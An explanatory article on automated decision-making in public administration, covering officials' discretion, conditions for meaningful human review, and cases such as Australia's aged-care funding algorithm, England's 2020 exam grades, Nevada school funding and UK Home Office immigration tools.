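# Automated public administration and the loss of meaningful human roles in border, welfare and education decisions

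## Officials, discretion and degrees of automation

Automated public administration is the use of software to make or recommend the state's decisions about particular people and institutions, such as who receives a benefit, who pays a fine, whom an officer stops at a border, or how much money a school gets. Some systems run without any official. Many keep one in the process, and much of the dispute about them concerns whether that official can still weigh the case and choose, or can only confirm the software's output.

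### A benefit claim from application to appeal

Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman who runs a small shop falls ill, closes it for the winter and claims a housing allowance. In an office that works on paper, a clerk notices that one document is missing, and either sends her away or accepts the form and asks for the document later. A caseworker then estimates her income, because her accounts are poor. He also decides whether her grown son, who sleeps at the flat four nights a week, belongs to the household. Counting him as a member would lower the payment. The law leaves the officials some discretion on each of these points. A superior signs the decision and the office sends the woman a letter. If she objects, a second official reads the file before the dispute reaches a court.

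Software can replace human judgement at every step before the objection. The online form cannot be submitted without the missing document. The tax authority's database supplies an income figure, but it is last year's, from when the shop was open. The program counts everyone registered at the address as part of the household, so only the son's registration matters, not his four nights. The woman may first meet a person when she objects, and by then that person is deciding whether anything justifies departing from the existing figure rather than working out what her income is. Correction can be awkward even when the official agrees with her. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax in which staff who withdraw a decision may be unable to delete its coded entry and can only add a note that the entry is wrong.

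A decision is automated when software, rather than a person, determines the outcome. Software that gives a score, summary or recommendation to an official who then decides is called decision support. The letter sent to the person affected can look the same in both cases.

### Why officials have discretion, and what they do with it

The clerk and the caseworker are street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with people and decide their cases. The term comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is still the standard account of such work and covers police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. His central claim is that their decisions, and the routines they invent to get through the day, add up to the policy that the public actually receives. For example, a legislature can vote for a housing allowance,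 but whether a shopkeeper with poor accounts gets one depends on the caseworker.

Lipsky thought managers mostly could not fix this with tighter rules. Some situations are too complicated for instructions. Police officers, for example, do not consult a manual during a fight. Other situations call for attention to the individual. The public wants judges to consider individual circumstances and teachers to notice what a particular child could do. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that the worker can help them. Rules can even increase discretion. The regulations of most American welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently.

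Scarcity shapes how officials use their discretion. Legal-aid lawyers responsible for 80 to 100 clients were typically working on about a dozen cases, and an observer in one court found that judges disposed of 72 percent of cases in a minute or less. Hiring more people does not necessarily help because, according to Lipsky, demand for a public service tends to grow until it uses up the supply. Officials therefore ration and simplify their work by leaving some files untouched, sorting people into types and responding to the type. The result is at best a decent form of mass processing and at worst favouritism and stereotyping.

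Lipsky's example from Boston shows that officials can use discretion unfairly. In 1968 the city's housing authority tried to integrate its projects racially by adopting a rule that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor, white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed the others routinely. Files went missing. Project managers did not report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the unattractive flats. The plan failed, partly because of how overworked officials used their discretion.

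### From street level to system level

When Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to machines, a Dutch office was already well on the way to doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of student grants in the Netherlands, where officials once knew most of their students and decided nearly everything about them. They could give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

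The office brought in machines in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. Printing from templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which determined in advance which facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. By the late 1990s students were increasingly entering the data themselves, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

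Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle every case and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials assess cases by following the computer's forms and decision trees, which leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials take no part in ordinary cases, and the key staff are those who design the system and link it to other systems.

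On this account, discretion moves to the designers, who have to turn each vague term in a statute into a definition that a program can apply. When designers translated the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system, they chose one reading, which the software applied generally and an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case the software decides under it, not just the cases of one caseworker.

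Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large "decision factories" that process thousands of files under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Law with an if/then structure converts easily into code, unlike law that tells an official to weigh several interests. Within those limits, their forecast has held up well. According to Zouridis and colleagues, computers made 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014, and they decided about 90 percent of the 11 million income-tax returns submitted each year.

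### The case for automation

The case for automating work of this kind is strong. Zouridis and colleagues credit the Dutch systems with much faster processing and far less paperwork, and the agencies no longer need hundreds of case managers. The systems also treat like cases alike, because they do not act on chance observations or personal opinions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (software that encodes specialists' rules) supported the official fully. Most of the errors occurred where that support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis infer that the screen-level office, where officials and software share the work, may be the worst of the three arrangements, which would mean that adding an official to a system does not necessarily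 make it safer.

Software costs can cancel out savings on staff, and the Dutch state abandoned several major system revisions at substantial cost. Automation removes the prejudice of individual officials, but it leaves any faults in the rules and removes officials' ability to notice when a rule does not fit a case. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a driver's fine on proof that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced case-by-case assessment. Bovens and Zouridis call this a new form of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity rather than partiality.

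A further objection to automation is that it may reduce the variety of moral judgment among officials. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) builds on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that officials bring different moral dispositions to their work and that these correct and complement one another. Some officials question an instruction or report a wrong, and an office that replaces many people with one system may lose that resistance. But the same variety makes a claimant's result depend on which official handles her case. Whether variety helps probably depends on the task. Several officials assessing whether a family is coping may well catch something that one would miss, but nobody benefits when they disagree about a child's age. *Digital discretion* (Busch and Henriksen), a review of 44 articles published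 between 1998 and January 2017, similarly finds that software that shapes or replaces officials' choices can strengthen ethical and democratic values and weaken professional and relational ones.

Some researchers also argue that officials kept much of their discretion. Zouridis and colleagues report research by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that staff in automated Dutch agencies still had room for interpretation and that the systems merely concealed it. Someone still decides how to enter an ambiguous fact into the computer. A caseworker who knows that the program will cut the shopkeeper's allowance can record her son as a visitor, and a manager who reads production reports and no longer talks to the caseworker will not find out. Inspectors have also behaved strategically to protect their discretion from enforcement software. Technical staff, meanwhile, have gained discretion.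 At the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes changes to the system. Management formally approves each change, but the developers shape much of the software.

### Kinds of software, and where the human stands

The older Dutch systems apply written rules, such as changing the benefit amount when a child turns six or twelve. The same facts always give the same answer, and in principle anyone can read the rules. But Zouridis and colleagues found that decades of additions had made the rules virtually untraceable, so that even IT experts could not separate them from the surrounding administrative code.

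A statistical model, by contrast, derives a score from past cases, such as the likelihood that a tax return contains an error. No legislator or programmer has specified which combinations of facts are suspicious. Agencies often use such scores to select cases and leave the decision to staff, but being selected still matters a good deal to the person concerned.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with several steps and takes actions in other systems. To process the shopkeeper's claim, an agent might request her bank statements, compare them with the tax record, draft the decision and enter the payment. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) consider public administration well suited to agents because its tasks are well documented, consistently structured and repetitive.

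Officials can have different roles alongside the same type of software. They may approve each case, as the Dutch grant officers did by pressing a button. They may review only exceptions, as child-benefit staff do when the system flags a claim as possible fraud or when a claim involves a birth abroad and missing data. Because the software selects these cases, no official sees a wrong decision that looks ordinary. Officials may also only set targets and limits in advance and read the totals afterwards, without ever seeing a claimant.

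Officials would find it hard to keep approving every step an AI agent takes. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials at six German agencies and found that oversight happened at set events, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and largely stopped once a project was approved. Because an agent produces far too many events to review this way, Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use agents to oversee them continuously. But the interviewees also said staff were so busy that they saw any extra supervision as a burden. Six people recruited through a course on AI are thin evidence about German government as a whole, but continuous oversight would take staff time at any agency.

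### Four conditions for meaningful involvement

An official can hold any of these positions without deciding anything. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer can understand the case, has time to examine it and can change the result. If the reviewer lacks the power, information, time or freedom to decide otherwise, the review is only a formal sign-off.

- Power to change the result: the official can override the software, that is, replace its result with a different one, before the decision takes effect.
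- Information about the case: she sees the facts and the reasons behind the output, and knows roughly where the system tends to go wrong.
- Time to examine it: her workload allows her to read the file and check what looks odd.
- Freedom to disagree without penalty: an override does not count against her in appraisals, targets or discipline.

Power and information also appear in draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarises in *Automated decision making*. The condition on time follows from Lipsky's one-minute court hearings. Freedom from penalty matters because, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, civil services keep officials in line through rewards and punishments, so officials who lose out by disagreeing will learn to agree. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee an independent judgement, because people are prone to automation bias,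 the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Two hypothetical offices illustrate these conditions. In the first, a caseworker reviews a recommendation to stop a man's disability payment. She can overturn it by clicking "disagree", but the screen shows a score of 82 and no reasons, her quota allows four minutes a case, and her manager receives a monthly list of staff who disagree more often than average. She has the power to change the result but none of the other three conditions is met, so her approval is formal sign-off.

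In the second office, software recommends refusing the shopkeeper's housing allowance because of last year's income. The official has her letter and tax record, an afternoon to review six such files, and the authority to pay based on his own estimate. His supervisor checks a sample of his decisions, whether or not they follow the software. He phones the shopkeeper, learns that her shop has been shut since November, and pays the allowance. He agrees with the software on the other five files. His involvement is meaningful in all six cases, so an agency's override rate is weak evidence of meaningful involvement unless one also knows what information its officials had and how much time they had to review it.

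## Decisions that staff may not change: aged care, exam grades and school funding

An official can have the file, time and training to reach a better answer than the software, but the rules can still forbid her to enter it. Australian aged-care assessors have worked under such rules since 1 November 2025. They interview older people who want help at home, and an algorithm then fixes how much funding each person will get. Similarly, teachers and schools supplied the data for exam grades in England in 2020 and school funding in Nevada, but a formula they could not overrule produced the results.

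### From the interview to the funding level

Australia pays for care at home through a programme called Support at Home. It has eight ongoing funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The assessors work for outside organisations, which received five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion from the federal health department in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) in *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials told a Senate hearing that a complex case can take up to three hours and that about 24 percent of assessments happen by phone, according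 to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The tool includes 11 clinically validated instruments, which assessors use where relevant. Assessors enter scored answers in fixed fields and can add free-text notes.

She then runs the algorithm. Internal papers that the department released under freedom-of-information law and a senior official's email, *Dot points on override* (Blackwood, 2025), describe its three layers. The first identifies what the person is able to do. The second measures how well their present arrangements meet their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make their case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that estimate a result from several weighted factors. By the department's description,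 the algorithm mixes written rules with statistics, although the audit office calls it "rules-based".

The result is a funding level, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help at home. A separate algorithm puts Support at Home applicants into priority categories, which affect how long they wait. The calculation does not use the free-text notes. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the senators that feeding them into the algorithm was "not practical", and that assessors use them afterwards to write a support plan, which helps the person decide how to use the funding. If an assessor notices something that the scored questions do not capture, it can therefore affect the support plan but not the funding level.

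The Aged Care Act formally gives an "assessment delegate" the power to approve someone's access to services and set their funding level. But the delegate has to apply the criteria in the Rules, and the department interprets those criteria as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm produced.

The software still has an override function, but on the eve of the new law the department issued a revised manual that confined it to short-term programmes, such as restorative and end-of-life care, and to places in residential homes. Assessors may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. They also cannot override the level for First Nations applicants, although they can choose culturally appropriate instruments during the interview. The papers released with Blackwood's email show that the system prompts users for a reason whenever they override a result, and that the department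 planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" about this while people adjusted, but an organisation that depends on the department for its contract still has an obvious reason to keep overrides down. If an assessment contains an error, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days.

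David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials at the hearing what the delegate was for. Atkinson called the delegate a check and balance who makes sure that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the algorithm's outcome is not the assessor's decision. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm", and to confirm that the entries describe the person accurately. The delegate's check has some value, because a wrong entry can produce a wrong level. But the delegate's approval of the funding level is a formal sign-off, since even a delegate who knows a good deal about the case may lack the power to act on it.

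### The case for removing the override

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home-support division, gave the government's reasons at the same hearing. He said that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved between 20 and 25 percent of home-care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent. Some people got more than they needed, and the old programme accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds.

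Some areas have older and sicker populations than others, and the raw shares do not adjust for that, but need alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 25 and 60 percent. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave funding unspent when no local provider has staff to send. Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, blamed limited capacity among providers when he faced criticism in November 2026 over a A$1.4 billion underspend in the new programme's first year, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

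The government has a better argument in scarcity. On 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the system had approved for them. When money is limited, an assessor who is generous to one applicant may lengthen the wait for others. Discretion also tends to favour applicants who can argue their case well, or whose families can. Lipsky's housing officials in Boston sympathised with the tenants they coached, but these were the tenants they liked.

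All this is a good reason to limit assessors' discretion, but not to remove it entirely. The department could have let them depart from the algorithm's level if they gave written reasons, and then audited those who did so unusually often. Assessors could override the tool during its trials. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early official guidance also promised them an override in the live system. The government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove it, but many assessors seem to have learned of this only around the launch. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, regards the resulting system as a betrayal of what the group intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

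### Consistency and accuracy

An algorithm can apply the same rule to every applicant and still place many of them at the wrong level. The Australian tool does not guarantee consistency between people either, because it gives the same result only when assessors enter the same information. Two assessors may score the same man's memory or mobility differently, especially if one visits him at home and the other phones. Some of the variation that the government wanted to remove has probably moved from the decision to what assessors enter.

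According to Hindustan Times, testing the accuracy of the Integrated Assessment Tool would mean assessing a large number of people, recording the care they then received, and checking whether it produced good outcomes for people with different levels of need. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person would need based on their answers, and designers worked from those scores. Experts disagree with one another, and each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate. The same article warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, particularly for people with cognitive problems or complex needs.

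The department usually answers such doubts by citing its trial, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the tool over three months from April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the data, and its report is among the papers released with Blackwood's email. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without letting it directly affect funding. It did not analyse the department's modelling, and it excluded from its scope whether the system would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker.

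The data were also sparse in some areas. Assessors used the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3 percent of cases, probably because few participants met the criteria for them. They rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A large sample can still include too few of the cases in which a formula is most likely to go wrong.

Two years later, shortly before the launch, officials prepared answers to questions they expected from assessment organisations. One question was how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the correct outcome once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. In their answer, officials cited the 22,000 trial assessments and promised regular monitoring. But those assessments record what assessors observed in 2023, so they cannot establish that a given funding level meets a given person's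 needs. The only outside review of the data had expressly left open whether software could take over the decision.

### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. The numbers changed considerably over the first half of 2026. Pugh gave the first set at the Senate hearing, which Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* dates to 1 April, and Liao reports the second.

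| | Hearing of 1 April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of finalised | 13% | 22% |

Of the 606 finalised requests in the June figures, applicants withdrew 215, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. These categories total 541, which leaves 65 requests unexplained. The department changed the decision in 22 percent of all finalised requests. The share rises to 59 percent if one leaves out the withdrawn, invalid and unexplained requests and counts only decisions that the department either affirmed or changed.

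Neither number measures the algorithm's error rate, because people choose whether to ask for a review. Those who believe their level is too low have far more reason to ask than those who received too much. Many with good grounds never ask, because they are frail, do not know the reasoning behind their score, or find the process too stressful. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If the pace since then has been similar, fewer than one assessment in a hundred has led to a request for review.

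It is also unclear what a successful review corrects. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules as the delegate. If so, they may change a level because someone entered a fact wrongly, but when the entries were accurate and the algorithm ran properly, they may affirm a level that a clinician would call inadequate.

The growth in requests is better evidence that something had changed. There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the previous arrangements, and 989 in about seven months after the launch. Publicity and a new programme would explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

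A log of overrides would have been more useful than any of these figures. If assessors could replace a result and had to record why, the department would soon know which kinds of cases the tool handled badly, even when applicants never complained. At the April hearing, its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged an outcome. Abolishing the override for ongoing home support removed both a remedy and one of the easiest ways to find the algorithm's mistakes.

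### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry because these decisions affect people's access to care and what they pay. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

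Anderson confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithm's result, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. He also found that the public had no adequate explanation of how the tool turns answers into results, and said it would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. EconoTimes reports that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. The commission recommended first that people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can understand and a way to challenge the decision, and that the software's rules be public. It also recommended that a body be given responsibility for checking such decisions.

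A year earlier, a department official had written to colleagues that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black-box model. Anyone who has the regression equations can indeed work through them, which is not true of many statistical models. But people outside the department did not have the equations, so the algorithm was still opaque to applicants. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, twenty days before the Ombudsman's report, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce the results.

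The Ombudsman found that the department's public statements about the trials gave the impression that the current tool had been tested and consulted on, when the testing and consultation had concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's account of the 104-page report, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications that their contracts required. This complicates restoring an override, which relies on the assessor's judgement. The department would first need to check its assessors' qualifications.

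Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. But according to Orange City Life, he said that many outcomes were inappropriate and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* notes that a complaint like this illustrates how a contested result can affect someone but does not test the system statistically. The investigation is strong evidence of poor administration, missing safeguards and particular bad outcomes, but the share of older Australians placed at the wrong level remains unknown.

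Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

### An override bill and a narrower route

In June 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill in Parliament to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output when their clinical judgement contradicts it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026) describes the bill as a potential reversal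 of one of the governing Labor party's more consequential aged-care reforms.

The Senate passed the bill around the start of July despite Labor's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes how Rae, under this pressure, promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism. A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In August the Australian Greens went further, demanding in *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) that the government start again. The Greens had co-sponsored the bill, and their claim that the tool's design leads it to under-assess people rests on a television investigation.

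The government has so far preferred to make exceptions. In June it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. It then announced an escalation procedure that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. According to Liao, an assessor can then revise the entries, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. Anderson doubted that the procedure would be enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

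An override lets the person who has just spent hours with the applicant correct the level before the decision takes effect. With an escalation, the same person has to persuade someone further away that the case is exceptional, and the applicant may wait in the meantime. Escalation should restrain generosity, and it means fewer people decide similar cases. But it will do little for an applicant placed one level too low, because such a case is not exceptional, even though the error may cost the applicant thousands of dollars a year.

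A Senate committee backed the broader remedy in November 2026. Its interim report on Support at Home makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, and Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, according to HeadTopics. Government ministers concede that the system "isn't always getting it right", and the government has promised an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, with a report to parliament in the first half of 2027.

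That review matters whether or not assessors can override the algorithm. If the algorithm consistently sets levels too low, assessors would have to overrule it constantly, and people whose assessors are hurried or timid would be left with the faulty result.

Australia may extend the approach to disability support. According to The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care*, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's needs. The scheme's law has traditionally required officials to decide whether a support is "reasonable and necessary". That evaluative judgement is much harder to convert into code than the age at which a child's benefit changes. Someone has to decide in advance what is reasonable for people whose disabilities and households differ widely, and that decision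 matters more the less officials may depart from the resulting budget.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, but students still needed grades for university and work. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to judge the grade each student would most probably have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students in that subject from strongest to weakest.

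In most subjects at most schools, only the ranking counted. Ofqual's interim report of August 2020 explains the method. For A levels, the exams that decide university places, the formula started from the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years. It then adjusted them for how this year's students had done in earlier exams. In simplified form, for any grade:

share of students receiving the grade = C + r × (q − p)

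Here C is the share of the school's past students who got the grade, and q is the share predicted for this year's students from their earlier exam results. The term p is the same prediction for the past students, and r is the share of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose that 20 percent of a school's past history students got an A or better. Their earlier results would have predicted 24 percent, and the earlier results of this year's group predict 27 percent. If Ofqual has everyone's earlier results, r is 1 and the school receives 20 + (27 − 24) = 23 percent. In a class of 30, that is about seven students. The top seven in the teacher's ranking get an A or better and the eighth gets a B, even if the teacher was certain that she deserved an A. A further adjustment kept the national results close to those of earlier years.

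The statistics were unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual used teachers' grades where a school had only about five students in a subject, and combined them with the statistical results for groups of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, so these schools kept more of their teachers' generous estimates. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

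When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1 percent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and 2.2 percent were higher. Ofqual had a serious reason not to accept the estimates, which would have given about 38 percent of entries an A or better, up from about 25 percent in 2019. Some schools had surely been more optimistic than others, so students of cautious teachers would have lost out. As in Australia, the formula protected people from differences between the professionals judging them.

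However, it did so at the level of whole schools, while grades are given to individual students. A gifted pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned an A* had little chance of one, whatever her teachers wrote, because the formula drew on earlier students' results. Such a method can get the national totals almost exactly right, but when Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it gave many students a different grade from the one they had achieved in the exam.

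Schools could appeal on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data or unrepresentative past results. Students could not challenge their teacher's estimate or their place in the ranking. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August and announced that each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of parliament that it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept the scheme. Teachers set the grades in 2021 without such a formula. Exams resumed in 2022, and in 2023 Ofqual returned grading to roughly its pre-pandemic standard.

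The reversal resolved the students' complaint by accepting the grade inflation that the formula was meant to prevent. The government could do this because higher grades cost it little directly, although universities had to find room for the extra students who now met their offers. Australia's government cannot as easily give every applicant the higher of two funding levels.

### Nevada's at-risk pupils

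Nevada pays schools a supplement for pupils "at risk". It used to count those from low-income families, but then switched to a score from Infinite Campus, a company that supplies schools with software for pupil records. The company's model uses data such as marks, attendance and home circumstances to estimate how likely a pupil is to graduate, and pupils with low enough scores count as at risk. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that the number of at-risk pupils had fallen from more than 270,000 in 2022 to fewer than 65,000.

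The count fell by three quarters because the state changed its definition of "at risk". The fall does not mean that hardship declined or that the old figure was wrong. A poor child with good marks and regular attendance counted as at risk under the old definition but not under the new one. The change is defensible, because a limited budget provides more for each pupil when fewer qualify, and poverty is a crude guide to who will drop out. But deciding which pupils a school budget should help is a political decision, and it is easy to mistake for a technical improvement when it is made through a more sophisticated score.

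Schools had few grounds to contest the score. They could correct a wrong attendance record or a missing mark, but a teacher who knew that a pupil's home life was falling apart could not add him to the list. A school that used its supplement to get a struggling pupil to attend and pass also risked losing that money, because the supplement depended on the data that had improved.

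## Immigration enforcement tools that make one answer easier

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change the algorithm's funding level. Immigration officials in Britain and the United States can reject their decision-support tools' recommendations, but doing so takes more work, or carries more risk, than agreeing. The recommendation becomes a default, the outcome that follows unless someone makes an effort to prevent it. Because a default leaves officials' legal discretion intact, its influence shows in the design of the screens and in what officials do when an agency changes the default, rather than in the rules.

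### A caseworker's screen at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out people for enforcement action. It piloted the tool in 2016 and has expanded it since 2019. IPIC applies written rules and does not learn from past cases. The Home Office uses one set of rules to prepare people for removal from the country, another to move people on immigration bail to digital reporting, and a third to help trace people who have lost contact with the authorities. Its data include nationality, criminal record, past detention, markers of ill health or vulnerability, and information from electronic tags.

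Most public knowledge of the tool comes from redacted training manuals that the department released after freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International, a London campaign group, goes through them in detail in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*. A manager sets up a working group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it. For removals, the manager can filter the recommendations by age or nationality, and a "get next" function sets the order in which caseworkers see them. The department's equality assessment mentions using such filters to find people for charter flights. By the time a caseworker opens a file, the software and a manager have chosen the person and the proposed action.

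The screen for a removal case has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The manual instructs the caseworker to check the department's main case databases too, then decide whether the tool's recommendation is appropriate. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

Caseworkers can accept a recommendation without explaining why. To reject one, they have to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, and they can add a comment if none fits. They also have to update the other databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. They need a reason to put a case on hold too, and the manual allows this only for a short time. They have 5 days to change an accepted recommendation and 20 days to change a rejected one.

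The manuals differ on how caseworkers should review a case. Under the manual for digital reporting, caseworkers should accept only appropriate recommendations and check that the personal details are correct. Another guide covers people whose applications failed under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. Under that guide, caseworkers should review the data before changing an earlier decision, but there is no such instruction for the original decision. The manual for reporting centres has no guidance on review, although the Home Office has said the tool's uses there include detaining people when they come in to report.

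Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations because approval is so much less work. The manuals only partly support this. Rejecting a recommendation involves choosing a reason from a menu, which takes seconds, although updating other databases takes longer. Accepting can also create work, since a caseworker who accepts a recommendation for digital reporting then has to set the person up by hand. The record each decision leaves may matter more than the work involved, because only a rejection includes a reason that a manager can question.

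The Home Office has a sensible reason to ask why officials reject a recommendation. According to the manual, the answers help it find faults in the rules and the data. Australia gave up this kind of information when it abolished the override. But wrong acceptances also reveal faults. Privacy International cites thousands of cases where the immigration system listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation based on a mixed-up record, the form does not prompt him to say what he checked. Asking for a short reason for either answer, or for a random sample of acceptances, would give the department more information and remove much of the imbalance.

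### The complaint to the regulator

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator. The complaint alleges that the Home Office tells migrants too little about how it uses their data, and that human review is so limited that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which data-protection law restricts.

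The complaint also covers a second tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. This tool automatically filled in parts of the review form before the caseworker had made a decision. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. However, a letter the department sent to a law firm in May 2024 referred to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

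The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject any IPIC recommendation they consider inappropriate, that officials review every recommendation, and that the tool does nothing beyond recommending. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not itself cause the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. That extra step is a safeguard only if the official looks at the case again, rather than copying the accepted recommendation from one system to another.

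In November 2024 the Commissioner sided with the department in a dispute over which documents it had to release. He wrote in his notice that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and only suggests which cases to take up first. But he did not examine how thoroughly officials review the recommendations, and he treated the data-protection arguments as largely a separate matter. Computer Weekly reported that his office was investigating the 2025 complaint and that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful uses of the tools. Privacy International's page on the complaint still listed no outcome in May 2026, and no decision appears to have followed since.

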